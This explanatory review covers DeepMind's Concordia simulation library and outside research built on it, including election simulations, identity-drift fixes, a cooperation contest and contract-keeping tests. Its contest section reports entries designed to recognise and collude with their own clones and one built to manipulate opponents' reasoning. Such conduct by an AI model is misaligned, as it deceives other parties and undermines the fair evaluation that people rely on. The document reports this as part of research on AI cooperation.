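# How Outside Researchers Have Used DeepMind's Concordia

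## How Concordia works and how far it has spread

Concordia is an open-source Python library for simulations in which language models play both the people and the world around them. Ten authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, released it in December 2023. The accompanying paper, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou et al., 2023), presents it as a tool for scientific research and for testing digital services on simulated users. Users supply their own language model, and the quality of the results depends on the model they choose.

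Concordia builds on agent-based modeling, a decades-old method of simulation in which many individual actors follow their own rules and the group outcome emerges from their interaction. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, the textbook case, households that mind only a little who lives next door still end up in sharply divided neighborhoods, although no household follows a rule that calls for division. The modeler has to write the rules, and critics have complained that this turns people into simple rule-followers or optimizers. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a 2026 review of the field, lists this objection among the reasons social scientists never widely adopted the method.

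In generative agent-based modeling, or GABM, a language model produces the actors' behavior instead. The modeler describes a person (age, job, temperament, what happened yesterday), and the language model writes what that person does next. Such an actor, called a generative agent, can respond to situations the modeler never anticipated. But nobody can read the decision rule in the code any more, because it is somewhere inside the language model, and changing the wording of the description may alter it.

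### One step of a simulation

Concordia borrows its structure from tabletop role-playing games, where players say what their characters try to do and a game master tells them what happens. In Concordia, a language model plays both the characters, called agents, and the game master, which decides the outcomes of attempted actions and tells the agents what they observe.

In an invented example, Alice has 5 coins and walks into a shop. The step begins when the game master sends her an observation, "The shopkeeper offers Alice a lantern for 8 coins." The library adds that sentence to Alice's memory, a store of plain-language statements. A text embedder converts each statement into a list of numbers so that the code can later fetch the statements closest in meaning to a query. Vezhnevets and colleagues took this memory design from the earlier generative agents project by Joon Sung Park and colleagues.

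A component is a module of an agent, such as its plan or identity, that adds text to the prompt the agent acts from. One component might search Alice's memory for her plans, pass what it finds to the language model, and keep the answer that Alice wants a light for the walk home. Another might hold a fixed description of her character. The library joins these texts into a prompt and asks the language model what Alice does. The model might reply that she pays 8 coins and takes the lantern.

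At this point Alice has only attempted the purchase. Money in this simulation is a grounded variable, which means the simulation tracks it exactly so that the story cannot contradict it. The game master's ledger shows that she has 5 coins, so the game master rules that the purchase fails and leaves the ledger unchanged. It then writes an event statement: Alice tries to buy the lantern, but she is 3 coins short and the shopkeeper keeps it. The game master records the event in its own memory, updates its own components, and sends new observations to whoever was in a position to notice. That includes Alice, who learns that she has no lantern, but not a friend waiting outside. Then the next step begins.

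Vezhnevets and colleagues write this loop as four acts of sampling from a language model $p$. In lightly adapted notation, with $m$ for the agent's memory, $z$ for the texts in its components, $Z$ for the texts in the game master's components, and each $f$ for a function that arranges text into a prompt:

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(z_t, m_t)) \quad \text{(component } i \text{ updates)}$$

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(z_t)) \quad \text{(the agent attempts an action)}$$

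$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(Z_t), a_t) \quad \text{(the game master writes the event)}$$

$$o_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(Z_{t+1})) \quad \text{(the agent receives an observation)}$$

Memory does not appear in the second line. Alice's memories affect her action only through a component, so if no component looks up the fact that she owes the shopkeeper money, that fact cannot affect what she does. Two researchers who give their agents identical biographies but different components are therefore running different experiments.

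Grounding matters because a language model writing a plausible story about a shop may have Alice buy something she can't afford. Without the ledger, a researcher counting purchases could easily include that one. A component can also contain ordinary code, so a modeler can add a price formula or a vote count to the narrative. The ledger's arithmetic is exact, but when Alice describes her action in free prose, a language model still has to read her sentence and work out that the transaction involves 8 coins. If it misreads the sentence, the ledger will record the wrong transaction.

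The library's introductory example puts four friends in a snowed-in pub, two of them quarrelling over a crashed car. Its agents choose what to do by answering three questions, which Vezhnevets and colleagues drew from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. How does someone like me behave in these circumstances?

Each question is a component, and the answers to the first two feed into the third. This design embodies a theory of human conduct in which people act by asking what is fitting for someone like them, whereas economists more often assume that people weigh costs and benefits. Users can replace the three questions because components are interchangeable, but a researcher who runs the example agent unchanged has adopted March and Olsen's theory, perhaps without meaning to.

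### The problem of validation

Concordia can work perfectly and still leave open whether Alice behaves like a person. Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 and issued an "open invitation" to other researchers to help set the field's norms for judging such simulations. The title of the 2026 review, which includes the phrase "central challenge", suggests that the field has not yet settled on any.

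*Designing Reliable Experiments with Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (García Navarro, Koneva and colleagues, 2024) is an early how-to guide for social scientists, written by four researchers in telematics engineering and one in communication at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. They divide a Concordia project into four stages: define the question, choose the tools and the language model, design the agents and their environment, then run the simulation. Their advice on reliability depends on what data a researcher has about real people. If the researcher has records of individual behavior, they recommend tuning the agents on one part of the data and testing them on another. If only aggregate figures are available, they recommend running the simulation many times and comparing the statistics. If there is no data, they suggest relying on common sense and logical reasoning.

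The first two pieces of advice are sound but familiar. The third is underdeveloped, and its example doesn't help: a 2024 Concordia contest that scored agents by their average returns across scenarios. A high return shows that an agent did well for itself, not that it resembles a person, and real people often do badly in such games.

Their own demonstration falls under the no-data case. García Navarro and colleagues invented a social media platform, ConnectNet, which has no official fact-checkers and promotes whatever gets the most engagement. They put five agents on it, using a model from the French company Mistral. Alice and Bob are influencers, Dana and Evan are ordinary users, and Charlie spreads misinformation. Each agent received random scores from 1 to 10 on the five personality traits that psychologists most often measure. The shared background told every agent that misinformation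 can spread quickly on ConnectNet, so if it does spread quickly in the simulation, the instructions are partly responsible. The demonstration is a useful tutorial that a newcomer could copy in an afternoon, but it provides very little evidence about misinformation.

### Where the term came from

Both the idea of generative agent-based modeling and its name were in circulation before the Concordia paper appeared in December 2023. Vezhnevets and colleagues use the name in their title and introduce the idea with the words "here we propose", but they also acknowledge that other frameworks had appeared the same year.

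The idea of simulated people with memories and daily plans comes mostly from *Generative Agents*, which Park and colleagues published in April 2023. They put 25 characters in a small virtual town and used a language model to generate what each one did every day. The characters stored their experiences, reflected on them and used them to make plans.

The term "generative agent-based model (GABM)" was in print by July 2023, when Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues at Virginia Tech used it for their model in *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* and listed it among their keywords. They simulated an invented virus in an invented town of 100 people. Once a day they gave GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, a short description of each resident, and its output determined whether that person stayed at home. Conventional code simulated everything else. Everyone who went out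 met five others on average, each contact between an infected and a susceptible person had a 10 percent chance of passing on the virus, and an infection lasted six days, so an early case infected about three others (5 × 0.1 × 6).

The researchers varied what the agents knew, with ten runs for each condition. When agents knew nothing about the disease, it infected nearly the whole town in a single wave. When they could feel their own symptoms, many stayed at home and the peak was lower. When they also read the daily case numbers, they began to isolate as cases rose. Total infections dropped, the epidemic lasted about twice as long, and some runs produced several waves. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents mimic real behavior. The agents did behave much like real people, but GPT-3.5 was trained on a lot of text about COVID-19, and renaming the virus does not remove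 what the model learned about how people behave in a pandemic.

Two more papers used the label before Concordia did. On 20 September 2023, the same four Virginia Tech researchers put it in the title of a paper, *Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023), which built a deliberately simple model of how a social norm spreads through an organization and tested how much changes to the prompt altered the results. In November, *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (Xiao, Yin and Shan, 2023), by an unconnected team in Florida and Hong Kong, used the abbreviation GABM for the epidemic work, as if readers would already know it.

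So Concordia did not coin the term, but it did widen its meaning. In the Virginia Tech epidemic model, the language model is used only to decide each day whether an agent stays at home, and code determines everything that follows. In Concordia's terms, nearly the whole world is a grounded variable. Concordia's agents can attempt anything they can put into words, so it needs a game master to decide what happens as a result. That freedom suits a negotiation or an election campaign, but the narrower design is arguably better for an epidemic because it gives the language model far fewer chances to make mistakes.

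Concordia also came as a general-purpose library, so researchers no longer had to build every part of a simulation themselves. For the November paper, Xiao and colleagues simulated how a township of more than a hundred agents would respond to lead in its water supply. They wrote their own planning system, a decision loop that ran every five simulated minutes, a formula for retrieving memories and a protocol for starting conversations. A team that began a similar project a month later could have taken much of that from Concordia and spent its time on the township.

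Later writers divide the credit similarly. García Navarro and colleagues use and recommend Concordia in the Madrid guide, but they cite the two Virginia Tech papers when explaining what GABM is for. In August 2024, the survey *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* still introduced GABM as a novel framework.

### How many people use it

Without a reliable dated citation count for the 2023 paper, the remaining evidence of Concordia's spread is its public record on GitHub, where DeepMind hosts the code. GitHub users can star a project, which is roughly like bookmarking it, or fork it, which makes a copy they can modify. On 10 June 2025 Concordia had 899 stars and 195 forks, according to the *Concordia* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. By 28 August it had 1,007 stars and 211 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *gdm-concordia* record. In January 2026 it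 had 1,133 stars, 32 of them from the previous thirty days, according to the *concordia* page on SourcePulse, another tracker. Stars grew steadily, by roughly thirty to forty a month, with no sign of a sharp rise.

Park and colleagues' code had 21,091 stars by April 2026, according to SourcePulse's *generative_agents* page, almost nineteen times Concordia's January figure. Starring a project takes little effort, and many people will have bookmarked Park's virtual town, a famous demonstration, without ever running it. Even so, a gap that wide makes it hard to argue that Concordia brought most people to the subject.

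Figures closer to actual use are also modest. Ecosyste.ms counted 2,768 downloads in one month of 2025, which normally includes automatic installations by other software. It found one outside code repository that lists Concordia as a requirement. The repository count surely misses some users, because it excludes researchers who fork the library or never publish the code behind a paper.

Outside researchers have used Concordia far more than they have contributed to its code. Of the 885 code changes that Ecosyste.ms had logged by mid-2025, four of the 2023 paper's authors made 807 and two of their co-authors made 15. An automatic updating tool made 27, and everyone else, including other DeepMind staff, made the remaining 36. DeepMind has also continued to direct the design. Its follow-on paper, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025), reworks Concordia so that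 the game master, like the agents, consists of interchangeable components. Researchers can then reconfigure the game master as freely as the agents, and use the same components for a social simulation, an interactive story or a test of an AI system.

A few works from 2026 give some idea of what a mention of Concordia in the literature means, but they are far too few to estimate proportions. *IMPACT* mentions the library in one sentence of its related-work section. Two other works are about GABM and use models that originated at Virginia Tech. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) reuses the epidemic model of Williams and colleagues, and a doctoral dissertation, *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), contains three studies that share a similar epidemic framework. This line of GABM research has therefore continued for three years without needing Concordia's code. If Concordia's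 design had influenced the field more widely than its code, some works would be expected to use its game master with other software, but none of these do.

The United Nations University's no-code tool, by contrast, runs on Concordia directly. *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (United Nations University, 2026) announced the release of the tool's source code. Two larger, earlier projects also run directly on Concordia: a simulator of an election on the social network Mastodon, and a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Vezhnevets and several others from the original team co-wrote that paper, so even some of the most prominent outside use has involved DeepMind's own people.

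## Simulated elections on a social network

*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi et al., October 2024) connects Concordia to a working social network. The team, centered on Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, wanted to test defenses against political manipulation by AI without manipulating real voters, which would be unethical. They set up a server running Mastodon, an open-source platform similar to Twitter, and gave Concordia's agents a simulated phone with a Mastodon app. When an agent posts or follows someone, the action goes through a real account on that server.

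### How the simulated voters work

Each voter starts with a name, a gender, a goal and a set of personality scores, which in the main runs were random values on the five standard personality traits. A language model uses this profile to write anecdotes about the person's life and condenses them into a backstory, which the software turns into memories. Every agent also receives the same background about the town, the candidates and how Mastodon works.

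Each finished agent then gets a blank Mastodon account, and the simulator fills in the profile and generates a network of followers. Everyone follows both candidates. Any two ordinary residents follow each other with probability 0.2, and if they don't, one follows the other with probability 0.15. Each agent writes an introductory post so that the first visitors have something to read.

A simulated day has 48 half-hour steps. Each agent opens the app at five steps that the simulator picks at random, and also has a 15 percent chance of opening it at every step, which comes to eleven or twelve sessions a day on average. An agent that opens the app reads its feed and chooses an action, such as posting, replying or following.

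The voters also have a component that looks up memories of each candidate and sums up the voter's opinion. In every condition, its prompt includes an instruction to consider how recent events affect that opinion, which pushes voters toward changing their minds.

At every step, the simulator surveys all the agents, who name the candidate they would vote for and rate each candidate from 1 to 10.

### The mayoral race in Storhampton

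Puelma Touzel and colleagues simulated one day of a mayoral campaign in Storhampton, an invented town of about 2,500 people with a shrinking supply of well-paid factory jobs. Bill is running on tax breaks for local industry and job creation, and Bradley is running on environmental regulation and social programs. The researchers ran the simulation with 20 agents and again with 100, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model of the time.

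In the control condition, the voters' only goal was to have a good day and vote. The team took this goal from Riverbend, a sample election in Concordia's code. Bradley led at the start, but Bill overtook him in the ratings during the day.

In the biased condition, every voter started out caring about a steady job and not at all about the environment. As expected, Bill led from the first survey to the last, since his platform matched the preferences the voters were given.

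The manipulation condition again used the control voters but made one of them, Glenn, a partisan for Bill with instructions to spread disinformation. Glenn also got ten scheduled app sessions instead of five. In the 20-agent simulation, Bradley's lead had mostly disappeared after five steps, but the race among 100 agents looked much like the control.

Bradley also lost his lead in the control run, but later, so Glenn's apparent effect was to make the loss happen sooner. In five steps, or two and a half simulated hours, Glenn would have opened the app once or twice at the rates the team set, and a typical voter about once. A couple of posts may have caused the early swing, but after so little contact it could also be a chance difference between two runs. With 20 agents, a single changed vote moves the tally by about five percentage points.

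Puelma Touzel and colleagues ran each condition once at each size. The closest thing to a repeat is a 20-agent simulation in the appendix, which replaces the random personality scores with social values from real survey respondents of the same age and gender. They describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is mildly reassuring, but because the agents are different, it doesn't show how much the original result would vary if the same simulation were run again.

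Two control runs could have ended differently, because the follower network and the app schedule are random, and so to some extent is the language model's choice of words. A single run can show that the software works and that an outcome is possible. It can also support a conclusion when the effect is large, immediate and written into the instructions, as with the voters who cared only about jobs. But nobody knows how far apart two control runs would have ended up, so a single run can't show whether Glenn mattered, or how much. The 48 surveys in each run don't solve this, since they question the same agents repeatedly within one story.

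Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that the larger town diluted Glenn's influence, so the number of manipulators would have to grow with the population. This is plausible because residents are equally likely to follow Glenn in both towns, but in the larger one they each follow about five times as many people, so his posts have more competition. Alternatively, the swing among 20 agents may have been noise. The survey curves fluctuated less with 100 agents, which fits either explanation.

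They also suggest that Bradley led early because language models tend to lean left, and that social interaction then overrode this tendency. Other research on the models' politics supports the first claim, but the second is a guess because no run removed social interaction. The prompt telling voters to reconsider the candidates might have produced the same drift without any posts.

### The group's later simulators

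The team has since rebuilt its software twice. Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues presented *SandboxSocial* at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in 2025. This version still ran on Concordia, though they describe it as moving away from the library's "complexities". Its personas are drawn from real Reddit users' posts, and agents can react to images through short written impressions. Storhampton also now has a newspaper, the Gazette, which posts real headlines that a language model has slanted toward one candidate.

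The current version, SiliSocS (short for Silicon Society Sandbox), followed in May 2026. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) say they build most directly on Concordia's design philosophy, but they criticize Concordia for giving no guidance on how to organize simulations into controlled experiments. In SiliSocS, a researcher writes down the question, the hypotheses, what will vary and what will stay fixed. The software stores this with each run's settings and random seeds, the numbers that determine the run's chance events.

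Sarangi and colleagues now write that random variation "demands repeated runs per condition", and they report 95 percent confidence intervals across seeds in a case study of how much agents engage with a platform. The 2024 election simulation had no such intervals. In another case study, GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the Storhampton voters, wrote posts with much less stylistic variety than the larger GPT-4o. Rewording the prompt that asks agents to act changed the variety between agents even more than switching models did. Simulating an election with only one model and one wording therefore leaves two important influences untested.

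SiliSocS no longer needs Concordia to run. Its design note, *ADR 0001*, explains that borrowing the library's structures had tied the simulator to Concordia's ways of representing agents and prompts, and that the developers wanted a smaller core of their own. An optional adapter remains for teams that want to import older Concordia agents, according to the project's *Concordia bridge* documentation page. The new core keeps Concordia's central idea, a game master with components, but implements it in separate code, an example that none of the 2026 works mentioned earlier provides. The developers report on the Social Simulation Sandbox project page that they have tested the simulator with more than 5,000 agents at once. A real Mastodon server is still one of the available settings.

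### Keeping candidates in character

An election simulation also depends on the candidates keeping consistent identities. In Concordia's default agent, a language model rewrites the agent's self-description at every step from the memories that seem most relevant. As the day's events accumulate, they can displace the older memories that made the agent a conservative or a city planner. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) call this identity drift and try to prevent it by keeping the facts about a person in a separate store.

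The second half of the name stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt before a language model answers. Here the text comes from a graph of facts such as "Alice, is politically, Conservative". Before Alice acts, a language model reads her current situation and picks the relevant kinds of fact, perhaps her values and beliefs if the subject is pollution. Code fetches the matching facts and turns them into plain sentences, which replace the usual self-description in her prompt.

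Platnick and colleagues tested this in Riverbend, the sample election that had also supplied the Storhampton voters' goal. Alice and Bob run for mayor, Charlie spreads disinformation about Alice, and Dorothy and Ellen are ordinary voters. Each run had seven steps, each covering one simulated hour. The researchers compared Concordia's default agent with ID-RAG and with a simpler alternative that pastes the candidate's entire list of facts into every prompt. Only Alice's and Bob's agent designs changed between conditions, and each candidate started every run with the same memories. The researchers ran each condition four times on each of three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

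At every step, the candidates took a 20-question quiz about themselves. The researchers used a text embedder to measure how close each answer was in meaning to the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. A separate model, GPT-4.1, rated how well each action fitted the candidate's identity on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers also recorded how long each run took.

| Model | Default agent's quiz score | Time, default agent | Time, ID-RAG | Time, all facts pasted in |
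|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.56 | 127 min | 19% less | 41% less |
| GPT-4o mini | about 0.53 | 524 min | 218 min | 409 min |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.51 | 120 min | less | least |

By the fourth step, ID-RAG agents scored higher than default agents on the quiz with all three models. The gain was clearest with GPT-4o mini, where by the last step Alice scored 0.58 with ID-RAG, compared with 0.51 for the default agent, and Bob scored 0.60, compared with 0.52. These gains are modest, given that the correct answers come from the fact graph and ID-RAG agents could search it during the quiz.

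The ratings of their actions are better evidence because they concern what the candidates did. ID-RAG improved Alice's ratings with both OpenAI models, and pasting in all the facts improved them further. Bob's ratings rose in the later steps when he had all his facts, but he stayed less in character than Alice. Platnick and colleagues attribute this partly to his views, which clash with an election centered on the environment. Bob is a "progressive" who values modernization over environmental protection, while Alice is a "conservative" who wants to protect the environment. A model that infers their views from these labels will get both partly wrong, so an explicit list of beliefs ought to help here.

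With Qwen, the ratings were near 9 in every condition because the agents had fallen into repetitive conversations. The measure rewards consistency, so a candidate who keeps repeating the same suitable remark scores very well even when the simulation has stopped developing.

The experiment provides good evidence for giving agents a fixed identity, but weaker evidence for searching through it. Each candidate's graph had only 16 or 17 items, which easily fit in a prompt, and with GPT-4o, including them all was both faster and better for Alice. Searching saved a lot of time with GPT-4o mini, and Platnick and colleagues think the full list may have overwhelmed that model. Searching would presumably matter more for an identity built from thousands of real records, which they eventually want to use.

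### What a simulation costs

With GPT-4o mini and the default agents, Riverbend took almost nine hours to simulate seven hours in the lives of five people. Platnick and colleagues attribute the delay largely to the agents' growing memories, which lead them into circular conversations that can continue until the game master steps in. Models smaller than Qwen2.5-7B couldn't handle the reasoning and the long prompts, and their runs ended in errors.

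The Mila team's simulation was also slow in 2024, originally taking more than eight hours to simulate a day with 20 agents. Puelma Touzel and colleagues cut this to less than two and a half hours, at a cost of 10 dollars, mainly by dropping the offline world and simulating only what happens on Mastodon. As a result, a voter can no longer hear about Bradley from a neighbor. The team also removed components that social media users hardly need, such as the agents' physical state, and ran much of the agents' processing in parallel, so 100 agents took only about three hours.

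Ten runs of each Storhampton condition with 20 agents would have cost about 300 dollars, at 10 dollars a run, and taken roughly three days if run one after another. The results would have done much to settle whether Glenn made a difference.

In *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks*, a comparison of software for building AI agents, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) measured how much delay Concordia itself adds. They work at Concordia University in Montreal, which has no connection to the library. They put "What is 2+2?" to GPT-4o-mini directly and then through each framework. The direct call took 495 milliseconds, and the call through Concordia took 30,564, about 62 times as long.

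Of the 30.6 seconds, 28.6 went on Concordia's own work and the rest on three calls to the language model. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Orogat and colleagues attributed the slowness to the way generative agent-based modeling operates. For a later revision, they wrote a minimal program with the same basic structure, in which an agent acts on a shared environment and the environment updates. It took 522 milliseconds, of which 13.7 were overhead. They concluded that the slowness comes from Concordia's implementation rather than from the approach.

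The minimal program leaves out a lot. It resolves actions in ordinary code, whereas Concordia's game master uses a language model to determine what happens. But even if the minimal program also made three model calls, at the speed Concordia's calls ran, it would need about two seconds, still far less than thirty.

The arithmetic question is a poor test of a simulation library. In the published log, Concordia turns it into a scene in which an agent in a dimly lit room finds the question on a sheet of paper, greets a "curious creature" and ponders. The game master then decides what happened, and the library writes a transcript as a web page. These steps are unnecessary for adding 2+2, but a researcher studying a negotiation would want most of them. Orogat and colleagues accept that social simulation may justify the extra steps, and their advice about speed applies to systems that must respond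 quickly or handle many requests.

Timing a single question also doesn't show whether the delay occurs once, when the simulation starts, or every time an agent acts. If the 28.6 seconds are mostly start-up, they hardly matter in an election that runs for hours. If they recur, 20 agents acting one after another over 48 steps would add more than seven hours. The Riverbend times suggest that the agents' behavior can matter at least as much, since the same library took four times as long with GPT-4o mini as with GPT-4o. Researchers would learn much more about how much time they could save by timing a full election and measuring the start-up, the model calls and the library's own work separately.

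## Testing whether AI agents cooperate and keep agreements

Two other projects use Concordia to study AI agents themselves, testing how well they cooperate with strangers and whether they honor contracts they have agreed to. In an election simulation, agents stand in for voters, so the results mean little unless the agents resemble people. These two projects don't need that resemblance, which removes much of the validation problem, but the researchers still have to show that their tests measure cooperation.

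### The Concordia Contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, ran the Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024 with colleagues from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London. According to the foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, the contest's main goal was to build a community of researchers. DeepMind's co-sponsorship gave contestants $33,000 in computing support.

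The December 2025 paper by Smith and colleagues shares six of its 18 main authors with the original Concordia paper, but the agents came from a much wider group. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final entries, with members from institutions including Peking University and a Colombian bank. The paper credits dozens of participants by name below its main authors.

Every entry in the contest ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Teams supplied only the scaffold, which is the code that handles the model's memory, prompts and choices, so the contest compared ways of building an agent around the same model. The rules also capped how often an agent could call the model.

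The contest's five settings are all mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Before the contest began, the organizers labeled each setting with the skills they expected it to require.

| Setting | What the players face | Skills expected |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | discouraging antisocial behavior, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
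| Pub coordination | Friends prefer different pubs but want to end up together | coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | negotiation, calculation |
| Labor strike | A strike raises wages for all if enough workers join, but strikers lose pay | discouraging antisocial behavior, persuasion, calculation |
| State formation | Two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance | negotiation, persuasion |

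Haggling takes place in a town called Fruitville, where two to four merchants bargain over several rounds. In a made-up example, apples cost the seller 2 coins each and the buyer can resell them for 5. Any price in between leaves both better off and determines how they split the gain of 3 coins per apple. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, so an agent that holds out for a better price risks losing the whole gain.

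In one published excerpt, a seller named Maeve Parsnipvale offers bruised apples for one and a half coins after telling the buyer she paid two. When the buyer offers one coin, Maeve comes down to one and a quarter. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarize the transcripts, and the summary includes praise for her flexibility and "cooperative intent". But by her own account, she is selling at a loss. She may have been bluffing about what she paid, but the summary doesn't address this, so it is weak evidence of good bargaining.

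### How the contest scored cooperation

Teams spent two months testing agents on public scenarios. The organizers then ran the final entries on 14 scenarios the teams had never seen. These used the same five settings but changed the time, the place, the number of players and the characters the organizers controlled. Learning a detail of a public scenario, such as the right price for apples in Fruitville, would therefore not help an agent in the new ones.

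Each scenario ran in one of two ways. In a resident test, most of the players were copies of the entrant and a minority were the organizers' characters. This showed whether the copies could keep cooperating when a few players didn't share their approach or tried to exploit it. In a visitor test, the entrant joined a majority of other players and had to work out how they did things. An agent could do well as a resident just because its copies thought alike, yet do badly as a visitor.

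Two teams tried to take advantage of this. The Secret AIgent entry was designed to recognize its own clones and cooperate with them, and Sherlock switched strategies depending on whether it detected likely colluders. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26.

The contest scored each agent on its own returns. Smith and colleagues defend this by saying they built the settings so that an agent does well only by finding deals that also benefit others. That is reasonable, but it relies on every setting working as intended, and the organizers deliberately included some uncooperative partners in the final round. At least one team instead described the environment as zero-sum and built an agent, named peace_agent, to manipulate its opponents' reasoning.

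Raw returns from a fruit sale and a strike are not comparable, so Smith and colleagues rescaled each one using the lowest and highest returns theoretically possible in that scenario:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{return} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

In an invented example, a merchant can lose up to 2 coins or gain up to 8 in a scenario. An agent that gains 3 coins scores (3 + 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.5. In a strike where wages can range from 10 to 60, an agent that earns 30 scores (30 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.4.

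### What the contest found

The mean score was 0.426, which doesn't mean that agents cooperated 43 percent of the time. Reaching the theoretical maximum may require partners to behave in ways that no entrant could have brought about, and there were no human players whose scores could serve as a benchmark. Scores also varied greatly between scenarios, with an average of nearly 0.9 in one.

The comparison with a reference entry called the "rational agent" is easier to interpret. Only five entries did clearly better than it. Most of the others were about as good or significantly worse, so months of work on scaffolds often failed to improve on the reference entry.

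The five highest-rated entries then played one another, along with the rational agent. Taehun Cha's agent won, after coming fourth in the first round. Cha had prompted it to look for common ground between the other agents while considering its own expected profit. MegaMind, which had led the first round, came last in the final on Elo, the rating system used in chess, and fourth under three alternative ranking methods. These changes in rank suggest that how well an agent cooperates depends a good deal on which other agents are playing.

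Smith and colleagues also estimated which skills agents struggled with. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. The general pattern is believable, but the individual estimates are uncertain because they rest on only five settings. In the list above, coordination appears only in the pub and following conventions only on the reality show. A low score in the pub could therefore reflect poor coordination or anything else that makes the pub difficult.

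The paper acknowledges other limits. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, which suggests that they had overfitted, tailoring their agents too closely to the public examples. Gemma 2 9B sometimes produced meaningless output. It was small even in 2024 and is now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The 14 text-only scenarios also cover only a small part of social life.

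In a survey of 20 teams, final ranks were closely related to how proficient the teams said they were with open-source code, and hardly at all to their skill in machine learning. Participants also complained of a steep learning curve, bugs in the tutorials and a change to the evaluation model partway through. The correlations are rough with so few teams, but some of the differences between agents probably reflected which teams could get Concordia working.

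### Borrowing the games without the library

The contest's settings also appear in work that doesn't use Concordia to run a simulation. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for coordinating AI agents whose preferences are hidden. The method keeps a table of probabilities for each agent's possible preferences and updates it from the agent's actions, instead of having a language model keep its guesses in the prompt. At least three of the paper's four authors took part in the contest.

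The researchers tested the method on pub coordination and haggling, among other tasks, but took only the payoffs from Concordia. Each agent picks an option and a fixed table gives the result, so the agents never bargain in conversation. In these tests, the method came within 1 percent of the best possible result in pub coordination and matched or beat every rival in all nine versions of haggling.

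This method probably would not do as well in the full contest. Concordia adds conversation to a payoff table, and the method seems to stop helping when conversation is involved. When Shi and colleagues tried it on open-ended dialogue in Sotopia, a separate test of social skills, it had no clear advantage.

### A catering contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) runs its agents in Concordia. The paper comes from a team at the National University of Singapore and the University of Washington, with no DeepMind authors. Its evaluation, ContractSim, gives the same scaffold to three far stronger models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, and has them negotiate and carry out a supply contract.

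In the main version, a customer with $200 wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. They exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. A valid contract must state the price of each dish, the quantities in each delivery and the amount of each payment. Once the customer accepts, the two can't communicate again. The contract runs for 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers meals in even-numbered weeks.

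The simplest environment has fixed prices and no accidents. The customer values a pizza at $12, a pasta at $6 and a soup at $3, and needs at least one of each per delivery. The ingredients for all three cost the caterer $8. Suppose they agree on five deliveries of that minimum order for $75 in total, with five payments of $12 and a last one of $15 (the contract is invented, but the values and costs are ContractSim's). The caterer spends $40 and makes $35. The customer gets meals worth $105 for $75, a gain of $30.

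By week 11 the last meal has arrived and the customer still owes $15. The customer can keep the money without any penalty in the game, and the caterer has no move left.

Other environments add uncertainty. In the harshest one, ingredient prices fluctuate, leftover stock can spoil, and as little as half of an ingredient order may arrive, though the caterer pays for all of it. A caterer with no stock must buy double the ingredients to be certain of filling the minimum order. This costs $24 on average, for meals that the customer values at $21. Leftovers that don't spoil reduce costs in later weeks, but there is little profit to share.

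The models reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations. To judge the deals, Sajja and Zimmermann calculated what each side could expect to earn if two conditional compliers carried them out. A conditional complier is a program that keeps to the contract, earning as much as it can within the terms, until it sees the other party break them. Then it stops paying or delivering.

By this measure, in the four environments with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average over three negotiations. In the harshest environment, only three of the nine did. A simple bargaining program that gradually lowers its demands found better deals there, so good deals were available. The models seem too ready to sign, since about 15 percent of the contracts across all environments left at least one side worse off than no deal.

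The models also made little use of natural language. They could have included a fallback, such as replacing a missing pizza with two pastas, but no contract contained one. When the researchers prompted them to consider such clauses, they added some, but this had little effect on how reliably the contracts could be fulfilled.

### Keeping the contract

For the second stage, Sajja and Zimmermann replaced the negotiated contracts with 180 prepared ones, and the partner with a program. This separates keeping an agreement from negotiating a sensible one. It also means that no model in this stage broke a promise it had made itself, and a model might treat its own promises differently.

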